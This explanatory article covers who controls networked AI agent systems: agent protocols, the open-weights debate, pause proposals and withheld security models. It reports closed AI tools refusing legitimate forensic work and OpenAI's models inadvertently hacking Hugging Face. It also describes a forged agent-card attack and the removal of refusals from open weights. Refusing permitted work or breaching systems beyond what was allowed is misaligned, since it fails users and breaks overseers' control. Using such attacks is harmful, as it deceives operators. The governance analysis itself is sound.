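# Open or centralised control of networked AGI systems, and who governs how they interact

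## What networked AGI systems are, and what controlling them means

Networked AGI systems are groups of general or near-general AI agents, often with different owners, that communicate, trade and delegate work to one another. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. For example, an agent might book a flight and file the receipt, and a networked agent might also pay another company's agent to arrange the visa. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about who should control these networks. They often argue about two questions at once: who may hold and run a powerful system, and who sets and enforces the rules when systems interact.

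Most agents today have a large language model at their core, a program trained on very large amounts of text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans a step, the software around it (the "harness") carries the step out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next plan. Extra software supplies tools and memory. A program that answers one question and stops lacks this loop, so the paper does not count it as an agent.

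A model's weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into an output. Some developers publish them as open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and offer hosted access, which lets them screen and log what customers send and cut customers off. The rest of an agent can be open or closed whether or not the model's weights are open. OpenClaw, an agent framework that appeared in January 2026, has open code. Microsoft built on it to make Scout, a product for companies, and added administrative controls.

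Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed threshold. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. It also treats as a serious possibility a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that has general capability as a whole, though no single agent does.

How close the agents of late 2026 come to AGI depends a lot on the kind of work. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against that time, and finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The tasks METR used until this autumn gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues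 (2026) published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a pace that amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

The same models do worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's figures for its own agents are similarly uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents complete without help 46% of research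 tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models.

### One financial report, four owners

In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, an orchestrating agent divides up the work of producing a financial analysis of a company. It sends a search agent to find market news and corporate filings. A document-reading agent extracts revenue and net income from the filings. A code-running agent computes trends from those numbers, and the orchestrator writes everything up.

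A good model could probably do all of this alone by now. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete three-hour software tasks, so gaps in skill were a strong reason to divide the work. That reason has since weakened, while price and access have weakened less as reasons. A cheap specialised model may read filings well enough, and another company may own the archive needed for the report.

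Each agent could have a different owner. For example, an investment firm runs the orchestrator, using hosted access to a closed model. A search company runs the search agent. A small software firm runs the document-reading agent on an open-weight model it downloaded, and a cloud company in another country runs the code. At how many points could somebody permit, watch, refuse or stop what happens?

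The model owner's servers generate the orchestrator's plan before any other agent receives instructions. The model owner can therefore read the request, decline to answer it, or close the investment firm's account and halt the job. Nobody has the same control over the document-reading agent. The developer of its model could train it to refuse certain requests before release, but after the download the developer can't see how the model is used or recall it, and the software firm can retrain it to remove those refusals.

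Each operator has different controls. The investment firm decides which tools its orchestrator may use, how much it may spend and at which steps a human must approve. The firm exercises much of this control where the agent connects to its tools. That connection uses an agent protocol, a shared technical standard by which agents reach tools or one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the standard for tools and data. In MCP's architecture, the application that contains the agent controls which connections open and enforces the consent rules, so whoever runs that application holds the power. MCP's designers tell developers to get a user's explicit consent before an agent calls any tool, but they acknowledge that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so a careless operator can skip the consent screen and still connect.

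To hire the others, the orchestrator needs a second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A). As the Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page describes it, agents from different organisations can use it to discover what others offer and delegate tasks without sharing their internal workings. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, reduces the standard to four objects:

- an agent card, a public file that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in
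- a task, the unit of work, with an identity number and a current state
- a message, which carries text, files or data
- an artifact, the thing the task produced

The orchestrator begins by reading cards, and whoever runs the directory that lists them can quietly exercise control by leaving an agent out. A2A has no standard registry, so each operator chooses a directory. The cards also need checking. Part two of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address, which would send the investment firm's documents to a stranger. A digital signature on the card reveals tampering, but the firm needs another way to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

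Once the orchestrator sends a task, A2A defines ways for both sides to refuse or interrupt it. The document-reading agent can reject the task. The orchestrator can ask to cancel an unfinished task, but a request to cancel a completed one returns an error. The code-running agent can pause and ask for authorisation, such as a password for a paid database. The orchestrator may then pause its own task and pass the request to a person at the investment firm. Under the specification, the pause itself authorises nothing, and a password supplied for one interruption does not automatically cover later requests.

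Watching is harder because A2A's designers assumed that the agent at the other end is opaque. The orchestrator receives a card, a task number and a series of states, but never sees the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. If the document-reading agent delegates its job to a fifth agent, the exchange need not reveal it. The people who maintain the standard can decide what a valid exchange looks like, but they can't stop one particular report. When they froze version 1.0 in March 2026, software written for version 0.3 could no longer communicate with an agent that offered only the new version.

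Payment adds another point of control because A2A leaves it to separate systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent, not a human cardholder, made a purchase. If the search agent had to buy a filing, any of them could then decline the purchase.

The four agents might meet on a marketplace that one company runs. That company would be a central host, a single party that runs the platform, holds the log and judges complaints for everyone on it. It can refuse entry to the code-running agent, read every order, block a delivery or suspend the orchestrator halfway through a job. No other private party in the example has such a complete view.

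Instead of using a host, the four owners could also keep a shared log of signed actions, with each owner holding a copy and checking it independently. This is harder when the parties have to keep information from one another. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes a travel booking in which three hotels compete for one budget and aren't allowed to see one another's terms. The shared log then splits into two-party channels, and only the hub that deals with all three hotels can see everything. In the financial example, the orchestrator would be the hub, so the investment firm would gain some of a host's advantages even though no one had appointed it as host.

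States govern all these parties, and they act on owners more than on messages. A government can demand a licence or a copy of the logs, forbid a service, or order a company to switch its machines off. But its authority ends at its border, so the investment firm's government can forbid the firm to use the foreign cloud company but needs the other government's help to act against the code-running agent itself. Courts and regulators also take months to act, while the four agents may finish their work in minutes.

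### Two questions behind one vocabulary

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) distinguishes three places for a safeguard: inside the model, through training; around a single agent, through prompts, monitors and permissions; and at the interaction point, where one agent's action takes effect on another. Whoever runs an agent controls or chose its training and monitors, and can switch the monitors off, so an outsider dealing with that agent cannot rely on either. At the interaction point, the other party, or someone acting for both, can check the action before it takes effect. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin all helped design a system that puts safeguards there, so they have a stake in this distinction, but it holds regardless of their product's merits.

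Who may hold and run a system is a separate question from who sets the rules between systems. The first concerns weights, computing power and accounts. The second concerns interaction rules, which cover what one agent may do to or with another, as distinct from how anyone builds a single agent. People in the debate conflate the two questions partly because they use the words "open", "closed" and "centralised" for both. Someone can consistently favour open protocols and want access to the most powerful weights tightly restricted. Any answer to one question can be combined with any answer to the other, as four versions of the financial report show.

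| | One company's platform sets the rules between agents | An open protocol, with no central host |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | Each owner runs a downloaded model on its own machines, but the agents may trade only on one marketplace. The host can expel an agent and cannot take away its model. | The owners run downloaded models and find one another through public agent cards. Any of them can refuse to deal; no private party can shut the whole exchange down. |
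| **Hosted access** | One company supplies the models and runs the marketplace. It can refuse the orchestrator's request, block the resulting order and suspend the account. | Each agent depends on a model owner that can cut it off. No model owner can settle a dispute between the investment firm and the search company. |

The bottom right cell already has many examples. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, more than 150 organisations support A2A, including Microsoft, and its backers when it moved to the foundation in 2025 included Amazon's cloud division and Salesforce. Both sell access to services on their own servers.

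In practice, power over one question can bring power over the other. A model owner that hosts access can set terms for how its customers' agents treat third parties, and can close the accounts of those who break them. A marketplace can admit only agents that run on approved models. The table separates the two decisions, but the same company may well make both. Centralised control, in which one or a few parties decide who may run a system or which actions in a network are valid, can arise from either decision.

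### What an operator loses at each boundary

How much this matters to an operator depends on whose agents its own agents interact with. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings, based on the minimum set of rules that binds every pair of agents in an interaction. The settings are one organisation's own agents, agents of known partners under a common agreement, and unknown agents on the open internet.

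In the first version, the investment firm runs all four agents itself. It sets their goals and permissions, owns the network they use and keeps all the logs. It can make the document-reading agent pass on a form with fixed fields (company, year, currency, revenue) instead of a loose paragraph, and it can roll the whole job back to an earlier state if a number looks wrong. None of this guarantees a correct report. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so a second agent's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But the firm can respond to every such problem on its own authority, by swapping a model or adding a check.

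With known partners, the firm loses that authority over three of the four agents. It can no longer inspect how they work or what they are doing, and the record of the job is split across four companies' logs. It cannot test the whole system unless its partners take part. Once the orchestrator has committed the firm to a purchase or handed over a client's data, the firm needs the partner's cooperation or legal action to reverse it. Companies may also interpret the same term differently. A field labelled "deadline" can mean the start of delivery to one company and the end of it to another, and both agents will continue without detecting the mismatch.

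In exchange, the firm gets a contract and shared procedures. The partners can agree on definitions, joint tests, liability and how to settle disputes, either among themselves or by accepting the terms of a mediating platform. A central host usually takes part by running such a platform. These arrangements affect the other agents through their owners, so they work only to the extent that the owners comply.

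On the open internet, there is no contract either. The orchestrator might hire a document-reading agent that it found an hour ago, whose owner it cannot identify and who owes the firm nothing. The firm cannot demand to know what model the agent runs on. No one has the authority to issue identities to everyone or to order a misbehaving agent off the network. Reputation scores are of limited help because agents can inflate one another's ratings. The firm may be unable to tell a misunderstanding from an attack. Much of what an agent finds there is also machine-made. Reid and colleagues cite work from Britain's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

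The firm still has power over its own agent. It can restrict the agent to a few harmless actions, treat every reply as possibly hostile, and cap how fast the agent acts and how much it spends. Or it can give the agent broad freedom but let it deal only with agents that have adopted the same voluntary standards for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues describe the second approach as polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority coexist, and they judge its infrastructure largely immature.

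Reid and colleagues spoke with insurers, banks, marketplaces and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. The main exception is coding tools that create helper agents. Customer-facing agents tend to follow a narrow script, often with only one agent active at a time. When an agent negotiates with another company, the other side is commonly still a person, as when Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers. The conversations covered a selection of firms at one moment in a fast-moving market, so these practices may already be changing.

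Reid and colleagues treat the move from one setting to the next as a choice an organisation makes at deployment. Their warning about customer service suggests that the move can also happen without the organisation choosing it. If a company builds a help-desk agent to serve people and a customer sends an agent to argue about a refund, the company's agent is then dealing with an agent that the company did not choose and whose owner may not have agreed to anything.

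## The case for centralised control

If the customer's agent in the refund dispute runs on a hosted model, the help-desk company can complain to the model's owner. The owner can suspend the customer's account, fix a fault once for every agent built on the model, or withdraw the model altogether. The developer of a downloaded model can publish a corrected version, but anyone with the old copy can keep running it.

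Advocates of centralised control start from this difference. Unreleased models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its rival OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In December 2026, the two companies responded with a joint statement that they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial models to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks (Anthropic, 2026). New safeguards would come too late for weights that had already been downloaded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 post published by the company that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

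### One careless holder among many

Copies that nobody can recall matter more when many people hold them. Suppose n parties each hold a system that could do serious harm, and each misuses it in a given year with probability p. Any one of them refrains with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one misuses the system is:

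1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder has a 1% chance of misuse per year (p = 1%), the yearly risk of at least one misuse is about 4.9% with five holders, 63% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with a thousand. To bring the risk with a hundred holders down to the level with five, p would have to fall twentyfold, to about 0.05%.

Real holders differ in how careful they are. If nine each have a 0.1% yearly chance of misusing the system and a tenth has a 20% chance, the total yearly risk is about 20.7%. Taking the system away from all nine careful holders lowers the risk only to 20%, while taking it away from the careless one lowers it to 0.9%. The least careful holder therefore largely determines the risk, which supports choosing holders well at least as much as it supports having few of them.

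The formula's result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If every holder runs the same model with the same flaw, they may all fail together. In the extreme case, either everyone misuses the system or nobody does, and the chance of any misuse stays at 1% however many holders there are. Such correlation makes a first incident less likely than the formula implies, but many incidents at once more likely. The formula also leaves out the possibility that other holders use their own copies to detect or block misuse, a check that a sole holder does not face.

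A company that hosts a model for a million customers still has a million possible misusers. It can lower the probability p that each one misuses the model by refusing requests and closing accounts. But hosting also makes their misuse correlated, because a trick that gets past the filter for one customer works for all of them until the company fixes the filter.

Nobody has a good estimate of p, and it isn't zero even for well-resourced companies that keep their models closed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

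### Who would hold the power

People who accept the argument so far still disagree about which few actors should hold control and what they should be able to decide. The simplest arrangement leaves both questions to the companies that train the strongest models. They already choose who gets access and on what terms, and they need no new law to do it.

Critics often accuse Anthropic of wanting to outlaw open-weight AI. The dispute intensified in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

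Amodei responded to this in his 27 July post. He writes that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead asks for limits on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

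The letter's signatories hold that wide access to capabilities helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and is worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if all went well. Amodei wants tests before release to settle such questions, but concedes that the tests would have to be global to be effective, and so would have to include China.

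How much power testing gives a central body depends on what happens when a model fails. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated 2 June, proposes a mild form of control. It would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

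The blueprint centralises information more than the power to approve releases. It calls for enforceable penalties for companies that fail to make required reports, and it would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised evaluation. OpenAI writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, yet under its plan a company could read an alarming evaluation, publish a reply and release the model anyway.

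Anthropic proposed a stronger regime eight days later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's regime for aircraft, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. Reversal only works for hosted models. With open weights, the government can only block the release, so a rule that treats both kinds of model alike on paper would have to be stricter in advance with open ones. Anthropic can oppose a ban on all open-weight models and still support a regime that forbids the release of particular weights.

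### An agreed way to stop

A further proposal would centralise the decision to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark want the world to have this option. They discuss recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people. They write that this has not happened and may never happen. But Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and they think recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

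Their conditions are demanding. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose equipment. A lab that secretly carried on could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the plan as an extremely complex process of arms control, which seems right, and Favaro and Clark themselves note that earlier verification regimes took decades to build.

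A single lab could pause tomorrow, but Favaro and Clark expect that this would do little more than change which lab leads. In the example above of ten unequal holders, the total risk barely changes if the most careful holder withdraws, and it can rise if the withdrawal helps a careless one catch up. The reasoning that favours few holders therefore also counts against a careful company withdrawing alone.

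### One project, or many shareholders

*AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers an extreme case of centralisation, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government without anyone planning it. If the project succeeded in making its AI follow the intentions of whoever directs it, its governing board would by default have final authority over how the AI behaves. If AI research by AI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and stop rivals from developing their own systems. The project would then decide whether to hand power back to others.

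Forethought's recommendations treat this scenario as a serious possibility. It recommends that governments lead the project, because companies' governance structures were not built for political power. Several governments should share control, so that if one turns authoritarian the others can oppose it. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global body, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to the latter. Voting weights would be fixed in advance so that no country could gain votes by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. The arrangement would expire after some years, when people could use advanced AI to help design a better one. Countries outside the coalition would get credible assurances about their sovereignty and a large share of the benefits.

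Forethought holds these views weakly, as work in progress, and doesn't claim the design is best all things considered. The argument also depends on a very fast and very concentrated jump in capability. If competitors catch up within months, the first project never gets the power that the design is meant to limit.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI and sell shares worldwide. Individuals, funds and even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any single country. The host government, most likely the US, would set safety rules, and could block a product or halt work on more advanced models until the company met certain standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes. The company might also place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder.

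Bostrom, a philosopher, takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. The one-company version is highly centralised. Governments could hinder the company's competitors, and the United States could waive antitrust rules to let the company buy them. With several companies, each has less power to keep a harmful product off the market, because a competitor may sell it instead. This is another example of the many-holders problem, in which competition leads one of the companies to give in.

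Wide ownership is meant to give powerful people in many countries a personal stake in leaving the company alone, and to give rivals a share of the profits, which may make them slightly less eager to race. Bostrom also argues that it is fairer than nationalisation, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who make up about 4.2% of the world's population, held equal stakes in a national project and everyone else held none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of shares.

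That comparison is better evidence about money than about control. Bostrom's example has share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom calls the vote numbers illustrative and wants both profits and votes to be widely distributed, but the calculation doesn't show that either would be.

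Bostrom and Forethought disagree most sharply about the role of the state. Forethought thinks a private company is the kind of project least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force if necessary. Bostrom wants laws, pledges and scattered data centres to make such a takeover as difficult as possible. He trusts established property law more than a new scheme for AGI, and points out that only a handful of congressional leaders even knew of the Manhattan Project. Forethought replies, in effect, that nobody has tested corporate governance on political power either.

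If AI progress is gradual, the host government can still regulate the company, and Bostrom's safeguards against seizure have little downside. If progress is sudden, regulators may be too slow, as Bostrom accepts, and the outcome will depend heavily on the values and competence of a few people in key positions. The model is meant for the period before full superintelligence.

### Holding back a model

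These are only designs so far, but companies have also tried withholding models from the public. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let about 50 partners use the model to scan their own code while the public had no access. The aim was for defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

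Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, when Anthropic began to admit more organisations. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that by October the company had merged the project with another access programme into three tiers.

Repairs have gone much more slowly. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger, which covers the flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings as of 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings, and the number of fixes had risen by 15.

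Those figures are accurate but make the result look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had published fixes for 629 flaws, whether or not they had answered Anthropic's report. Anthropic had so far reported only 5,087 findings to maintainers. Maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about, so 629 out of 5,087, or about 12%, is a fairer rate than the 0.6% implied by VulnCheck's numbers. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

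Still, 12% is low for a scheme meant to get flaws fixed first. There are too few people to check the flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Maintainers then have to check the reports again. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used data-transfer program curl, spent hours on five findings that Anthropic had labelled as confirmed, and only one turned out to be a real vulnerability, of low severity.

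VulnCheck also traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But one would also expect few attacks if the head start had worked, and there is no way to know how many there would have been if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

The head start that limited access gives defenders is getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before the company publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. Anthropic reasons that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found with another, and that other capable models, including GLM-5.3, are now in circulation. It therefore no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. Limiting access to the model helps mainly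 to the extent that defenders can use a few weeks well.

### Holding back a discovery

The cryptography statement of 5 December 2026 concerned knowledge as well as models. While testing unreleased systems, researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography. They told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies named no affected algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

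Anthropic had been much more open in July 2026, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The paper describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication put nobody at risk. The December weaknesses, however, are in cryptography that people rely on now.

Secrecy may harm defenders less here than it did with Mythos Preview. A maintainer has to know about a software flaw to repair it, but a bank can protect itself from the December weaknesses by moving to the post-quantum standards, without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI are making the same move, and have brought it forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

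Secrecy did have drawbacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how the lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Neither the companies nor the US government had revealed whether the findings merely weaken the algorithms or break them completely. Someone deciding how urgently to replace a hospital's systems therefore has to rely on their assurances.

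The case also shows how little a single company can achieve by keeping a discovery secret. Two labs found such weaknesses independently, and they note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". They argue against restricting AI research into cryptography because adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. The same reasoning applies to the labs' own secrecy, which can delay an attack but can't prevent someone else from working out the same mathematics.

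### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to models on their own servers, so rules that make models harder to download could bring them customers. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". Fortune (2026) reported in August that he thinks Amodei uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, eliminating competition from start-ups and open models. The article also repeats a second-hand claim that Amodei said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world.

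The proposal for a pause met the same suspicion. Fortune (2026) noted that when the proposal appeared in June, Anthropic was preparing to go public and was valued at almost $1 trillion. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher quoted in Outlook Business, argued that the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not intend to take.

Amodei concedes that a ban on open weights would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that this "has never been my goal". The tests Amodei supports would also apply to closed models, and would exempt the less capable models that start-ups and academics tend to build.

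A purely commercial explanation doesn't fit the facts very well. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI depend on the same business model as Anthropic but still signed the letter for open weights. A government with the power to block releases could also block Anthropic's. Anthropic's offer to pause is weaker evidence of good faith. The company expects that it would stop if other leading developers verifiably stopped, but it gives up nothing by saying so as long as nobody can verify that they have.

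Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) reproduces, suggested that the lab with the best model make an immediate sacrifice by giving everyone else access to the model while not using it for its own frontier research. He offers this as a test of whether Anthropic means what it says, and does not himself want to slow AI down. The proposal is flawed as a way to stop progress, since the second-best lab could use the model to overtake the first, but it is harder to dismiss as a criticism because Anthropic's own figures show how much its best models speed up its work.

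A released model can't be recalled, and risk grows with the number of holders, whatever anyone's motives. Motives matter more in the design of the tests, because companies with an interest in the outcome are proposing the rules. Under OpenAI's blueprint, evaluators would judge a system as deployed, with its safeguards in place. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so a careful evaluator would have to assume that somebody will. A hosted model keeps its safeguards, so the same underlying model could pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. That difference may accurately reflect the risk, but it would also give hosted models a commercial advantage over open rivals such as Kimi K3, which is too close to the frontier to benefit from an exemption for weaker models.

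## The case for open and decentralised systems

Opponents of centralised control use "openness" to mean two different things. Some want developers to publish model weights so that anyone can run a powerful model alone. Others want many people to run one system together over a network that nobody owns. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is building such a network, thinks that simply publishing weights is dangerous.

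### The letter of July 2026

The best-known case for publishing weights is Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Anthropic did not sign. Accounts differ on who organised it. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* credits Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, published the letter in his first post on X. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed at first, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to Scott's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026).

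The signatories' main argument is economic. Start-ups and universities can build on an advanced model without training one, and can use a small, cheap model wherever it is good enough. For example, the software firm in the earlier financial report runs its document-reading agent on a downloaded model, so it keeps clients' filings on its own machines and can continue working if the developer raises prices or goes bankrupt.

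They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them on release and can hardly trace modified versions. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that a few closed models are single points of failure, which can break in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask the US government to pay for computing power and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

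Many signatories would profit from this. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could raise chip sales for firms like Nvidia. The signatories also include Mozilla and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, which don't sell chips.

The security argument was tested the same week, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Closed AI tools refused to help with the forensic work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 actions. Fierce Network takes this account from Nvidia, which has an interest in it. Even so, it is good evidence that defenders need a fallback, though weaker evidence that the fallback has to be open. A closed lab could give known investigators a version that refuses less, much as Anthropic did for its Glasswing partners, but it would be difficult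 to arrange this before an attack.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, also argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, while a free model on each device could spot phishing messages and read logs. These tasks are fairly modest, so the argument supports publishing models well behind the frontier much more than publishing the strongest ones.

Defence has to improve even if governments dislike open weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want societal resilience to become central, rather than relying only on aligning models and preventing their spread. On this view, a hospital must be able to withstand an attack by a capable model under any policy, and a ban on open weights adds less safety than it seems to. But they accept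 that slowing change can provide valuable time, so their position allows some restrictions.

The history of encryption gives some support to the prediction that models will spread. Bedor (2026), in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, recalls that the United States once treated encryption as military technology. It opened a criminal investigation into Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP in 1991, and let Netscape export only a weakened version of its web encryption. Many Americans also used the weak version because it was easier to get, but strong encryption still spread around the world. However, training a frontier model requires a data centre, unlike writing PGP, so a government has a better chance of finding the few companies that can train one and acting before they publish it.

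### Who can switch it off

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, worries most about who will control people's access to information. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) contains a transcript of his speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week. LeCun expects everyone to carry a personal assistant, perhaps in a pair of glasses, that hears what they hear and answers most of their questions. No such assistant can be unbiased, and if a handful of American and Chinese companies make them all, those companies' biases will shape what everyone learns about politics and culture. LeCun therefore wants a wide choice of assistants, for the same reason that people want a diverse press.

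Most countries can't afford to train a leading model alone, so LeCun helped start Project Tapestry, in which partners train one together. Each partner trains on its own computers and texts, then shares the resulting model parameters without sharing the texts themselves. The partners use these parameters to build a shared model, which each can then adapt to its own language and needs. As the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) puts it, "open weights alone do not make pretraining participatory", because most of the world only downloads the result.

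Groups from India, Japan, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and several European countries have joined, as have Nvidia and Intel. LeCun thinks their model could surpass the proprietary ones. It may need to do so to be widely adopted, since he also says that people will use whichever system is best.

He is much less persuasive on misuse. He calls the dangers "very widely overstated" and compares limits on access to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. But in the same speech he says today's systems are smart in only two areas, coding and mathematics. Coding is the skill hackers need, and Mythos Preview had already found thousands of software flaws by the time he spoke.

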